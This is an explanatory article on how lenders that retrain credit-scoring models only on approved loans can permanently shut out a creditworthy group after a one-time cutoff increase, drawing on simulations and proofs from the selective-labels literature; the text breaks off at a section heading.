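# How a one-time change in a lender's approval cutoff can shut a group out through repeated retraining

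## How a lender's model learns from the loans it approves

Credit scoring means estimating how likely a loan applicant is to repay. A lender, or a company that sells scores to lenders, fits a statistical model to records of past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. The model turns an applicant's details into a number, such as a repayment probability of 0.85 or a credit score like the FICO score common in the United States. The lender approves applicants whose number is at or above a cutoff (also called a threshold) and denies the rest.

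Lenders refit their models as new loans mature, and all of those loans went to people they had approved. This can matter a good deal when a lender changes its cutoff. Suppose a lender raises its cutoff for a year during a recession and then restores it. Some applicants who qualified before the recession may no longer qualify, even though their circumstances and the cutoff are the same as before, because the lender has since refitted its model on loans to other people.

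### From application to retraining

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) divides the process into three repeating steps: fit, predict and collect. A loan applicant supplies details, called features, such as the loan amount, income, debts, years in the current job and credit score. The model uses these features, *x*, to predict the probability of repayment, and the lender makes the loan if that probability clears the cutoff. Once the loan has been repaid or has defaulted, perhaps after two years, the lender adds the features and outcome to its data and fits the model again, which completes one retraining round.

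*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the same loop using a variable *O*, which equals 1 when the score is at or above the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The lender observes *x* for every applicant but observes the outcome *y* only when *O* = 1.

A lender will learn the outcome of a running loan once it matures, but no amount of waiting will show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because that applicant never received a loan. Lenders can estimate these missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference.

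Machine-learning researchers call this condition selective labels, where "label" means an outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending, where human loan officers had made all the past decisions. If the model would have denied a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check the repayment records to see which was right, but it had no such records for applicants whom the officers had turned away and the model would have approved.

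Repayment outcomes can be missing for most loan applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) covers 390,644 applications from 2012 to the online lender LendingClub. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. Repayment outcomes are therefore on record for fewer than 14 percent of the applications.

### The cutoff and the model

A loan denial can result from the model's prediction or from the rule that turns the prediction into a decision. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) treat these as two functions, one from features to an estimated probability and the other from that probability to yes or no. Baumann (2025) makes the same separation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, with a uniform threshold as the simplest decision rule.

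The cutoff and the model's estimates can change independently. Suppose the model rates an applicant at 0.82 and the cutoff is 0.80. If management raises the cutoff to 0.85, the applicant loses the loan even though the model hasn't changed. If the cutoff stays at 0.80 but the next round of retraining lowers the applicant's estimate to 0.78, the applicant also loses the loan, without any change in policy.

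The cutoff determines which applicants become borrowers, and so which loan outcomes the lender has when it next fits the model. A change to the cutoff can therefore alter the model the following year.

### Why lenders raise cutoffs

The most obvious reason for a lender to raise its approval cutoff is that it expects higher losses. In the spring of 2020, as the coronavirus recession began, JPMorgan Chase started requiring a credit score of at least 700 and a 20 percent down payment on most mortgages, according to Fortune's *Why it's suddenly harder to get a mortgage* (2020). A spokeswoman said the changes were temporary and attributed them to the unclear economic outlook.

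Liability rules can have the same effect. Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect monthly payments, must advance missed payments to the investors who hold the mortgage bonds and recover the money only later. When Congress let borrowers with government-guaranteed mortgages postpone up to a year of payments, low-scoring borrowers put more strain on servicers' cash, even though the government guaranteed the loans. According to Fortune, Wells Fargo raised its minimum credit score to 680 for government loans it bought from smaller lenders, while the Federal Housing Administration would insure a borrower with a score of 580.

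Capital and supervision can also affect lending standards. In the Federal Reserve's *The July 2020 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2020), banks that had tightened business lending mostly cited the economy, but sizeable shares also cited their own capital position or concerns about new laws, supervisory actions or accounting rules. Those reasons were given for business loans, not credit cards. For credit cards, the share of banks that had raised their minimum credit scores exceeded the share that had lowered them by at least 50 percentage points.

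Lenders also lower their cutoffs after raising them. In its October 2021 survey, the Federal Reserve found that banks had, on balance, lowered minimum credit scores for credit cards and, to a lesser extent, for car loans. Temporary increases are therefore ordinary in consumer lending, but it is unclear what happens afterwards to the people they exclude.

### Three causes of lasting exclusion

A group can stay shut out for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

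The simplest reason a group stays shut out is that the higher cutoff is still in force. The lender's estimates may be accurate. An applicant rated at 0.85 gets no loan because the minimum is 0.90, but would qualify as soon as the lender lowered the minimum to 0.85. The minimum scores that lenders applied to US mortgages after 2008 are an example, at least at first.

A subtler cause of exclusion is the loss of data about a group. Suppose the lender has always rated a group at about 0.85, with a cutoff of 0.80, and then raises the cutoff to 0.90. It makes no new loans to the group. This doesn't harm the estimates at first, because the old loans are still in the data. But many models use only a limited span of past loans, called the training window, and the group's loans eventually drop out of it. The model then extrapolates the group's rating from other people's loans. If the new rating is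 0.83, the lender approves the group again when it restores the old cutoff, and new outcomes soon improve the estimate. If the rating is 0.76, the lender denies the group even at the old cutoff, so it sees no new outcomes and the next retraining round starts with the same lack of data. When the denials continue through every later round, the result is persistent exclusion, which Chien and colleagues call censoring.

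A short training window can lead to this state. A lender that keeps every old loan can also reach it if it never made many loans to the group and its estimate was unreliable from the start.

Exclusion can also last because a denial damages the applicant's own credit record. *FairSense* (2025) describes an applicant who, after one rejection, applies to several other lenders. Each lender makes a hard inquiry, a formal check of the credit file, and these inquiries lower the applicant's score. A denied applicant also loses the chance to build a credit history by repaying a loan. A model trained on ample evidence may therefore still reject the applicant, because the applicant's features are now worse.

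Lost evidence, a standing rule and damaged records can each exclude a group, but only lost evidence requires retraining. A lender that fitted its model once and never retrained it could still exclude people in the other two ways. Restoring the original cutoff removes a standing rule but may not fix lost evidence or damaged records. New data on the group would repair lost evidence but would not remove inquiries from anyone's file. The causes can overlap, so it is hard to tell from approval rates alone which one is excluding the group.

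A feedback loop arises when a decision changes part of the system that produces later decisions. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five kinds, according to which part changes.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | Members of a group with many denials stop applying |
| Individual | The applicant's real ability to repay | A loan or a refusal alters a household's finances |
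| Feature | The applicant's recorded details | Repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it |
| ML model | The data for the next model | Only approved loans add outcomes |
| Outcome | Whether the borrower repays | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

In these terms, lost evidence is an ML (machine learning) model loop. It exists only because the lender's decisions control which outcomes enter the data. A lender that received outcomes for everybody could retrain as often as it liked without creating this loop. A damaged record is a feature loop when the person's score falls, and an individual loop when the denial hurts their actual finances. A standing rule involves no loop.

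The outcome loop, by contrast, affects people who do get loans. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) opens with the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high rate. The added burden then helps cause the default. Pagan and colleagues point out that several loops can run at once in the same lending business.

### Why estimates that are too low persist

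Later data corrects some errors in a lender's model better than others. If the model rates a group too high, the lender makes loans to it, some of the loans fail, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. But if the model underestimates a group and puts it below the cutoff, the lender makes no loans to it and gets no outcomes that could raise the estimate.

In an invented example, 85 percent of a group repays, the cutoff is 0.80, and the lender estimates the group's repayment rate from 25 past loans. If six or more of those loans default, the estimate is 0.76 or lower and the lender wrongly denies the group. By the binomial formula, this happens about 16 percent of the time. With 400 past loans, the chance of a wrongful denial would be well under 1 percent. If the cutoff were 0.84, still below the group's true rate, five defaults would be enough for a denial, and the chance with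 25 loans would rise to about 32 percent. Raising a cutoff therefore excludes people who fall short of it and also makes the lender more likely to wrongly deny a group whose true rate is above it, especially when the sample is small.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a learner that refits its model after every round on approved cases only can permanently reject a type of applicant it should approve. In the example, this type makes up a tenth of the population and has no features in common with the rest, so other borrowers' outcomes provide no information about it. Its true expected outcome exceeds the cutoff by a small margin τ, no larger than 1/√*n*′, where *n*′ is the number of examples of that type in the starting data. Because outcomes are noisy, the first estimate has a fixed chance of falling below the cutoff, after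 which the learner rejects every applicant of this type and gets no more data on them. The expected loss from wrong decisions grows at least in proportion to τ times the number of rounds, so more rounds do not fix the problem. The assumption of no shared features is extreme, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that two subgroups whose features overlap only a little could be in a similar position.

Psychologists and organisation theorists know this pattern from human behaviour. People return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a bad meal, so they seldom discover when a bad meal was a fluke. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) traces the name of this asymmetry to Denrell and March (2001). *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that beliefs end up biased even if a bad impression only leads to a smaller sample, whereas earlier theory assumed that sampling stops.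 This suggests that if a lender approves fewer members of a group, even without rejecting them all, it may be slower to correct an estimate of the group that is too low.

As D'Amour notes, a wrong approval appears in the lender's accounts as a loss, while a wrong denial does not appear there and mainly harms the applicant. Not every long-excluded group deserves loans, since some would have defaulted. But Chien and colleagues stress that the lender cannot tell them from the people who would have repaid, because it has no repayment records for either.

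### What AUC measures

Lenders and researchers often judge a scoring model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen repayer a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Random guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

Suppose three applicants who would repay have scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two who would default have scores of 0.70 and 0.40. Of the six pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, the model orders five correctly and gets one wrong, 0.60 against 0.70, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the lender applies a cutoff of 0.65, it lends to the applicants at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 and sees only their outcomes. The observed AUC is then 1, because the model ranks these three correctly and the calculation leaves out the repayer at 0.60, whom it underrated.

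A lender measures observed performance on its own borrowers, whereas true performance covers all applicants. Chien and colleagues can compute both because they simulate the population and therefore know every applicant's outcome. A real lender ordinarily has only the observed figure. AUC depends only on how a model ranks applicants, so moving the cutoff does not change a given model's true AUC, but it can change the observed AUC by changing who is in the sample.

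### Who is at risk

Small groups are at risk of being shut out because, as the binomial example shows, a handful of loans is weak evidence, and a few unlucky defaults can lead the model to stop approving the group. People with short credit files have a related problem, because the model has few features for telling reliable applicants from unreliable ones.

Fewer Americans lack a credit record than much of the literature states. Many papers, including one by Chien and colleagues, give a figure of about 26 million, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, published in 2015 for the year 2010. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, revise that figure to 13.5 million, chiefly because the original data left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, collections or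 closed accounts. For December 2020 they estimate 7.0 million adults, or 2.7 percent. A further 9.8 percent, roughly 25 million people, had a file that was too old or too sparse for a common scoring model to score. Many people in both groups may never have applied for a loan.

Groups defined by a combination of features are the hardest to notice. Chien and colleagues give the example of applicants under 35 who have no credit card. A lender may have thousands of loans to people under 35 and thousands to people without a card, but almost none to people in both groups. Approval rates by age and by card ownership would look normal even while the model denied everyone in the overlap.

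## A simulated lender that raises its cutoff once

Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that raises its approval cutoff once and then keeps retraining as usual. A group that makes up 15 percent of applicants gets no loans in any later round, although its members repay more often than other applicants. The lender's own performance figures hardly change, and if anything they improve.

How far this carries over to real lenders depends largely on which records the simulated lender has when it starts.

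### The simulated loop

The simulated lender repeats the fit, predict and collect steps described earlier. In period *t* it fits a model *p̂*ᵗ to its data *D*ᵗ, approves applicants for whom *p̂*ᵗ(*x*) exceeds the cutoff ρ, and adds their outcomes to the data to form *D*ᵗ⁺¹. People it has denied apply again in later periods, alongside new applicants. The lender never removes data, so it has no training window.

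Chien and colleagues call persistent exclusion censoring. A system censors applicants with features *x* from period *t* onwards if, without outside intervention, every model from then on denies them. Because the definition covers all later periods, a lender that has denied a group five times in a row cannot yet know whether the group is censored. In a simulation, "all later periods" means every period up to the last, which is the twelfth in the paper's main experiments.

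### Four causes

Chien and colleagues list four ways a system can reach this state, and do not claim that the list is complete. They give an example of each and compare it with a system that lacks the problem.

| Cause | What the example changes | Observed AUC, with / without the change | True AUC, with / without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative starting data | The starting data contain no repaid loans to the group | 0.811 / 0.795 | 0.660 / 0.756 |
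| Uneven data quality | Records show 40 percent of the group's repayments as defaults | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.738 / 0.826 |
| Operational change | The lender adjusts its approval rule once | 0.790 / 0.774 | 0.638 / 0.756 |
| Distributional shift | One feature has a mean of −5 instead of 0 for the group in the starting data | 0.787 / 0.756 | 0.614 / 0.756 |

The paper's example of the first cause is redlining, in which American lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, often near predominantly Black ones. The lenders never learned whether the people they refused would have repaid.

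The data-quality example needs only arithmetic. Of 100 group members with a favourable feature, 70 would repay. If the records show 28 of those repayments as defaults, the recorded repayment rate is 42 percent, and a lender with a cutoff of 50 percent denies them all. (The observed AUC of 0.500 in that row is uninformative. The figures match an AUC computed from yes-or-no decisions, and all approved applicants have the same decision.)

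### One change to the intercept

In the operational-change experiment, each applicant has two ordinary features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a marker *Z*, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The log-odds of repayment are

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *Z* − 0.5.

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a repayment probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 1 to about 0.73. If two applicants have the same *x*₁ and *x*₂, the group member is therefore more likely to repay.

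The lender uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fitted coefficient, adds a constant *b* (the intercept), and treats the total as the log-odds of repayment. Lowering *b* has the same effect on decisions as raising the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender approves anyone whose total is above 0. If it subtracts 0.62 from *b*, it approves only people whose original total was above 0.62, the same people it would approve by keeping *b* and raising the cutoff to 0.65.

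Chien and colleagues adjust *b* once, in the first period. The lender then refits *b* along with the other coefficients, but every later model still denies everyone with *Z* = 1. The overall approval rate stays close to that of the lender that made no change, so someone tracking only the volume of lending would not notice the exclusion.

The simulation isolates the effect of lost evidence from other causes of lasting exclusion, because the strict rule ends after the first period and being denied does not make an applicant's features worse.

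### Why the damaged model looks better

With the change, the observed AUC is 0.790, against 0.774 without it. The true AUC is 0.638, against 0.756.

The damaged model does worst on pairs that match a repayer from the excluded group with a defaulter from outside it, because it ranks the repayer too low. Under the repayment formula, the group supplies about a fifth of all repayers, and these pairs make up roughly 18 percent of the pairs used to compute the true AUC. The observed AUC includes few or none of them, because the lender has stopped collecting outcomes for the group. It mostly measures how the model ranks other people by *x*₁ and *x*₂, which the model does well.

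The apparent gain of 0.016 is too small to mean much on its own, because the unchanged lender's observed AUC varies by more than that between experiments (0.795, 0.774 and 0.756), although the baseline seems to be the same each time. The main experiments provide better evidence. They use eight processes for generating applicants, seven artificial and one named after German credit data, with ten runs of each. In all eight, the lender that excludes the group has the higher observed AUC, by 0.011 to 0.036, and the lower true AUC, by 0.053 to 0.106.

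A real lender would not notice the apparent gain, because it has only one history and no unchanged version of itself for comparison. It would see an AUC of 0.790 and have no reason to worry. Chien and colleagues also tried three measures of how well a model's stated uncertainty fits the outcomes, and found little difference between the collected data and the full population. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns more generally that, when labels are selective, testing a model only on cases with known outcomes can be highly misleading, particularly for measuring fairness.

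### What the lender starts with

Raising an accurate model's cutoff equally for everyone cannot by itself explain why this group is shut out, because its members remain more likely than others to get a loan however strict the lender becomes. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ both follow a standard normal distribution, an accurate model with a cutoff of 0.5 approves about 64 percent of the group and 36 percent of other applicants. Subtracting 1 from *b* lowers these shares to about 36 and 14 percent, and subtracting 2 lowers them to about 14 and 4 percent.

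Chien and colleagues do not report the size of the adjustment or whether the lender keeps any older loans to the group. They describe the lender as starting from "a sample acquired from a one time adjustment" to *b*, which suggests that the strict rule had already shaped the first data set. This lender is more like one that opens during a recession than one that has made loans for twenty years and tightens for a single year. Because the loop never discards a record, the older lender would keep fitting its models to its earlier loans to the group, and those repayments would support the group's estimate.

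The main experiments start from an even less favourable position, because Chien and colleagues delete every repaid loan to the group from the starting data and leave the defaults in. With no safeguard, the group's approval rate is then between 0 and 0.4 percent in six of the eight processes, where an undamaged lender approves between 33.5 and 65.5 percent. Their text gives the rate as 0 percent throughout, but their results table shows 2.7 percent in a process with linked features and 1.4 percent in the German credit process, so the exclusion in those two was severe but incomplete. *Learning through Recourse under Censoring*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, states more openly that the permanent denial arises in systems that begin with a model that denies the group.

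The experiments therefore show that retraining may fail to readmit a group once the lender's model denies it. They provide much less evidence about how often a temporary increase in the cutoff would produce such a model.

### When missing loans lead to denial

A lack of data on a group does not by itself cause denials. The simulated lender fits its logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Writing *v* for the coefficient on *Z*, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ for those on the other features, it minimises

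(total prediction loss on the records) + (λ/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *v*²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that no loans to the group remain. Then *Z* is 0 in every record, *v* is always multiplied by zero, and no value of *v* fits the data better than any other. Only the penalty depends on *v*, and it is smallest at *v* = 0. The model therefore scores a group member exactly like an outsider with the same *x*₁ and *x*₂.

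This score is too low, because the true coefficient in the simulated population is 1, but it is not low enough to shut the group out. The lender would approve about 36 percent of the group instead of 64 percent. Those borrowers' repayments would enter the data, *v* would rise, and the lender would approve more of the group in the next round.

The published AUC figures also suggest that missing data doesn't fully explain the result. By a rough calculation from the repayment formula, setting *v* to 0 lowers true AUC by about 0.01, while ranking the whole group below everyone else lowers it by about 0.13. The actual loss in the cutoff experiment was 0.118. It seems that group membership sharply lowered applicants' scores in the fitted models, which can happen in a penalised regression of this kind only if the data include some defaults by group members.

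#### A few bad outcomes

The number of defaults needed to shut the group out depends on how much the applicants vary. Suppose the other coefficients are correct, λ is 1, and the only loans left from the group are five defaults by people whose other features gave them log-odds of 0.5. The fitted *v* is then about −1.4. The lender still approves about 9 percent of the group, those with the highest *x*₁ and *x*₂, and more than nine in ten of these borrowers repay, so the group recovers. With fifty such defaults, *v* falls to about −3.2 and the approval rate to about 0.5 percent. If 15 group members apply in each of twelve rounds, the expected total is less than one approval.

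Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, prove results of this kind for hiring. In their model, firms hire one worker after another, share the records of past hires, and always pick the candidate with the highest predicted skill. The two groups are equally skilled, but firms estimate a separate formula for each. They call it "perpetual underestimation" when no firm hires from a group after the initial sample. When each round brings one candidate from each group and the candidates vary enough, the underestimation corrects itself, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak and the firm hires the underrated minority candidate.

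If each round instead brings one minority candidate and a larger number from the majority, some majority candidate nearly always looks better, so the minority can stay shut out with substantial probability. Ten majority candidates for each minority candidate are enough for the theorem to apply over 1,000 successive hires. This result does not transfer directly to lending, where applicants have to clear a cutoff and do not compete for a single place. In lending as in hiring, though, a group whose members differ widely in their other features has a better chance of getting someone past a pessimistic model.

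#### Other routes to denial

Some lenders may decline applicants when they have too few comparable loans. Under such a rule, a lack of data leads to denial regardless of how the regression treats *Z*, and the denial preserves the lack of data. A similar thing can happen if a lender counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study a similar labelling error in medicine, where a data set may count patients who never had a test as healthy. They call this error "disparate censorship" when it differs between groups, which is not the same as the censoring that Chien and colleagues define.

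Fitting a separate model to each group creates a further exception. In Komiyama and Noda's formula, a group with no past hires has coefficients of zero, so every member has a predicted skill of zero. If a lender fitted a separate penalised logistic regression to each group and penalised the intercept too, a group with no loans would get log-odds of 0, or a repayment probability of 0.5. That fails a cutoff of 0.80, and also the cutoff in the simulation, because Chien and colleagues require a probability above 0.5.

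Correlated features can also keep a group shut out under a shared model. For example, members of a group might earn much of their income in cash, so that their recorded incomes understate their ability to repay. While the lender has loans to the group, a positive coefficient on *Z* corrects for this. Once those loans are gone, the coefficient returns to zero, and the lender treats their low recorded incomes like anyone else's. If almost all members then fall below the cutoff, the correction never comes back. In other cases, correlated features can help some members get approved, as may have happened in the paper's linked process, where the group's approval rate was 2.7 percent.

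Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give a general condition under which a "greedy" learner can get stuck on an inferior policy. A greedy learner always takes the action that looks best on current data and never experiments. It can get stuck if there is a "decoy", a false account of the world that agrees with the truth about everything the learner observes while following the inferior policy, and that makes this policy look best.

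A lender's inferior policy could be to approve good applicants outside the group and deny everyone in it. The false belief behind this policy is that group members mostly default, which the lender cannot disprove from loans to other people. This particular decoy does not exist if the lender's model cannot represent that belief, for instance because it doesn't use *Z* or anything correlated with it.

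Slivkins and colleagues prove that a decoy gives the greedy learner some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever. They also find that the greedy learner succeeds with a linear model and sufficiently diverse cases, but can get stuck in almost every problem if it assumes only that similar cases have similar outcomes. A lender that replaces a logistic regression with a more flexible model might therefore lose some protection against getting stuck, because other borrowers' results would be less useful for predicting repayment in a group it has stopped lending to.

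A strict period can even work in a group's favour. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reports Rambachan and Roth's result that, under certain conditions, a model trained on approved applicants favours a group that past decisions were biased against. This can happen if loan officers held the group to a higher standard and used information missing from the data. The members they approved would then be unusually good risks given their recorded features, and the model would attribute their success to the group as a whole.

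### Five loans

A temporary increase in the cutoff can exclude a creditworthy group even if no repayments are deleted. Suppose 70 percent of a group repays, and the lender normally approves a group if at least 60 percent of its recorded loans were repaid. This group should therefore be approved. During one strict round, the lender makes only five loans to the group, and these are its only loans left in the training window when the normal rule returns.

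With two defaults, the recorded repayment rate is exactly 60 percent and the lender approves the group. With three or more, the rate is 40 percent or lower and the lender denies it. If each loan has a 30 percent chance of default, the probability of three or more defaults in five loans is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163.

So the group has about a 16 percent chance of being excluded under the normal rule. With 100 loans in the window, the chance is about 1 percent.

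| Loans to the group in the window | Chance that the recorded rate is below 60 percent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

The risk of exclusion falls slowly at first, and even after twenty loans the group has a one-in-nine chance of being excluded. Any single group is still far more likely to be readmitted. But a lender has many small groups among its applicants, and if twenty were in this position, it would wrongly exclude about three on average.

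The calculation assumes that the loans succeed or fail independently and that the five borrowers are typical of their group. The second assumption is questionable. If the strict rule selected better risks, and each of the five had an 85 percent chance of repaying, the probability of exclusion would be under 3 percent. But lenders often tighten in recessions, when more borrowers default. If a recession cut each borrower's chance of repaying to 55 percent, the probability of exclusion would be about 41 percent, even if the group's repayment rate later returned to 70 percent.

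The example also assumes that the lender judges the group only on its own record, without using other borrowers' loans or data bought elsewhere. The exclusion may not last if the bad record expires. If the window keeps moving, the five loans eventually leave it too, and the group has no record. A lender that keeps using the last recorded rate, or that declines groups with no record, will keep denying this one. A lender that scores applicants on their other features may start lending to the group again.

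### Evidence from other studies

A simulation of this kind can show that an outcome is possible under stated conditions, but not how common it is. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they induce the exclusion by hand. It is not known how many real groups are in this position.

No replication or critique of the one-time cutoff experiment appears to have been published. Related work supports the weaker claim that wrongful denials tend to persist under ordinary retraining. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining only on approved cases can fail badly, even in a population that never changes. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) studies the same setting, which it calls the "bank loan problem". It describes false rejections as self-reinforcing, and in its experiments a method designed to counteract them consistently outperformed a greedy learner. *Long-term Fairness with Selective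 Labels* (2026) compares learning methods in three partly artificial environments where outcomes appear only after acceptance. Its proposed method came close to the fairness of a learner that saw every outcome, which suggests that the obstacle of missing outcomes can be overcome. Neither of these last two studies raises a cutoff once and then restores it.

Chien and colleagues had to simulate repayment outcomes, but a real lender can observe them, even for applicants it would normally reject, if it is willing to bear the losses. In *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023), a lender that had approved about 44 percent of 311,200 past applications did this by approving every application in a test set. A similar test after a temporary increase in a cutoff would show directly whether the lender was still denying people who would repay.

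## A proof that retraining on approved borrowers can go wrong

In Chien and colleagues' work, the lender goes wrong in a handful of artificial populations, with starting data chosen to cause trouble. Valdrighi and colleagues ask more generally whether a lender that keeps refitting its model to approved borrowers will reach the model it would have reached with everyone's outcomes. They prove that the lender's model can end up as far from that one as the permitted range of models allows, even with unlimited data. They also propose a repair that does well in a simulation, but it needs a number that a lender cannot work out from its approved loans.

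### When retraining settles down

The proof builds on a theorem about retraining with complete data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models whose predictions affect the population they describe. For example, once a bank scores people on how they pay their bills, some will pay them differently. A model fitted to last year's applicants may then be wrong about this year's, so the bank refits it, and the applicants react again.

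Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. "Risk" here means a model's average prediction error, not the risk of default. θ denotes the model's coefficients, and *D*(θ) denotes the population, both features and outcomes, that results from using the model. In each round the lender chooses the θₜ₊₁ with the smallest average error on *D*(θₜ). A model is stable if this step returns the same model, so the lender gains nothing by retraining.

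One example is a biased coin. Each case has a feature *X* of +1 or −1, and the chance of a positive outcome is 0.5 + 0.2*X* + 0.1θ*X*, where the last term is the model's influence. (The numbers are illustrative.) The model predicts 0.5 + θ*X*. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and approaches the stable value 0.2222…. However, the model with the smallest error on the population it produces has θ = 0.25. It exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of case, but it also makes the outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict.

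Most work on retraining aims for the stable model because it is easier to find. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking whether a model is stable takes only the data that model produces, whereas finding the best model requires knowing how the population would respond to every possible model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

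- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population moves when the model changes. If ε is 0.1, changing the coefficients by one unit shifts the features and outcomes by at most 0.1 on average.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much a shift in the data changes the direction and strength with which the data pull on the coefficients. A high β means that a small shift can pull the model hard.
- Convexity, γ, measures how steeply the error rises on either side of the best model. If the error curve is a narrow bowl, the best model stays more or less in place when the data shift, but in a shallow bowl it can slide a long way.

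Write *G*(θ) for the model that the lender gets by retraining after it has used θ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two models θ and φ,

distance between *G*(θ) and *G*(φ) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and φ.

If the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the two models closer, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the initial distance between the models by more than 99.9 percent. Without such a condition, retraining may never converge. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The lender's refitted model then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever.

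The theorem implies that a one-time change has no lasting effect, as long as the lender sees every outcome. In this framework, the population responds only to the model now in use. A lender that used an unusually strict model for one year would therefore gradually return to the same stable model as before.

### Two types of applicant

With selective labels, the lender sees only part of *D*(θ). Valdrighi and colleagues show how much this matters with an example small enough to work through by hand.

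The two types of applicant differ in one feature, *x*, which is −1 for 90 percent of applicants and +1 for the other 10 percent. All applicants repay. The lender's model gives each applicant a score of θ*x*, where θ is between 0 and some maximum *B*, and the lender approves scores of 0 or more (a predicted repayment probability of at least 0.5).

With everyone's outcomes, the average loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ).

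The first term comes from the majority. They all repay, but any θ above 0 wrongly gives them a repayment probability below 0.5. The slope of the whole expression is σ(θ) − 0.1, where σ is the logistic function that turns scores into probabilities. Because σ(θ) is at least 0.5 in the permitted range, the loss rises as θ goes from 0 to *B*, so the best choice is θ = 0. Everyone then scores 0 and gets a loan.

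Suppose the lender learns only from its approved borrowers. Under any θ above 0, the majority score below 0 and get no loan, so the records contain only people with *x* = +1, all of whom repaid. The loss on these records, log(1 + e^−θ), falls as θ grows, so the lender picks θ = *B*. The distance from the full-data answer is then *B*, the largest possible in the range, and *B* can be any number.

If *B* is 5, the model predicts a 99.3 percent chance of repayment for the approved type and 0.7 percent for the rejected type. The lender turns away nine in ten applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The model's average loss on the lender's own borrowers is 0.007, which looks close to perfect. Across all applicants, its average loss is 4.5, compared with 0.69 for the model that approves everybody.

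Nobody in this population reacts to the model, so the sensitivity ε and the ratio are both 0, and retraining with full outcomes finds the right answer in one round. The error therefore comes entirely from the missing outcomes.

The example also shows how a one-time change can have a lasting effect. A lender that starts at θ = 0 approves everyone, sees that they all repay, and stays at 0. If it used θ = 0.01 for just one round, it would reject the majority, move to *B* at the next refit, and remain there.

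But the lender's model is deliberately crude. It has no intercept and θ cannot be negative, so no permitted model can represent the fact that everyone repays. If the model had an intercept and both coefficients were penalized equally, repayments by the approved type would raise both coefficients by the same amount. The rejected type would then score 0 and get loans again. So the example proves that retraining on approved borrowers has no general guarantee, but we can't use it to estimate how often an ordinary scoring model would fail this way.

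### Starting with too high a cutoff

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) had already proved a related result for a population that never changes. The lender starts with a rule stricter than the best one. Suppose that in each round *t* the update has only a small probability δₜ of approving anyone the old rule rejected. Then the chance that the lender has still not found the best rule is greater than 1 minus the sum of these probabilities. If the probability is 1 percent in each round, the chance that the lender still hasn't found the best rule after twenty rounds is more than 80 percent.

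The proof depends mostly on its assumption about updates. This assumption suits learning methods that change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data, because a strict lender may have no defaults to learn from. Logistic regression is different because it extends its fitted curve to people below the cutoff and may rate some of them highly enough to approve them.

Kilbertus and colleagues therefore also simulated a new bank that lends based on FICO scores. The bank makes money if at least 70 percent of its loans are repaid, but it does not know how repayment varies with the score. It picks a minimum score between 500 and 800, lends for a while, fits a logistic regression to the results and then follows that model. When the initial minimum was 650 or higher, the learned rule was essentially useless. More lenient starts could lead to nearly optimal decisions. The simulation drew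 10,000 applicants for each starting minimum to show that the failure did not come from a shortage of data. Even with that many applicants, the bank had to guess the repayment curve at scores where it had never lent.

### Putting limits on the unknown

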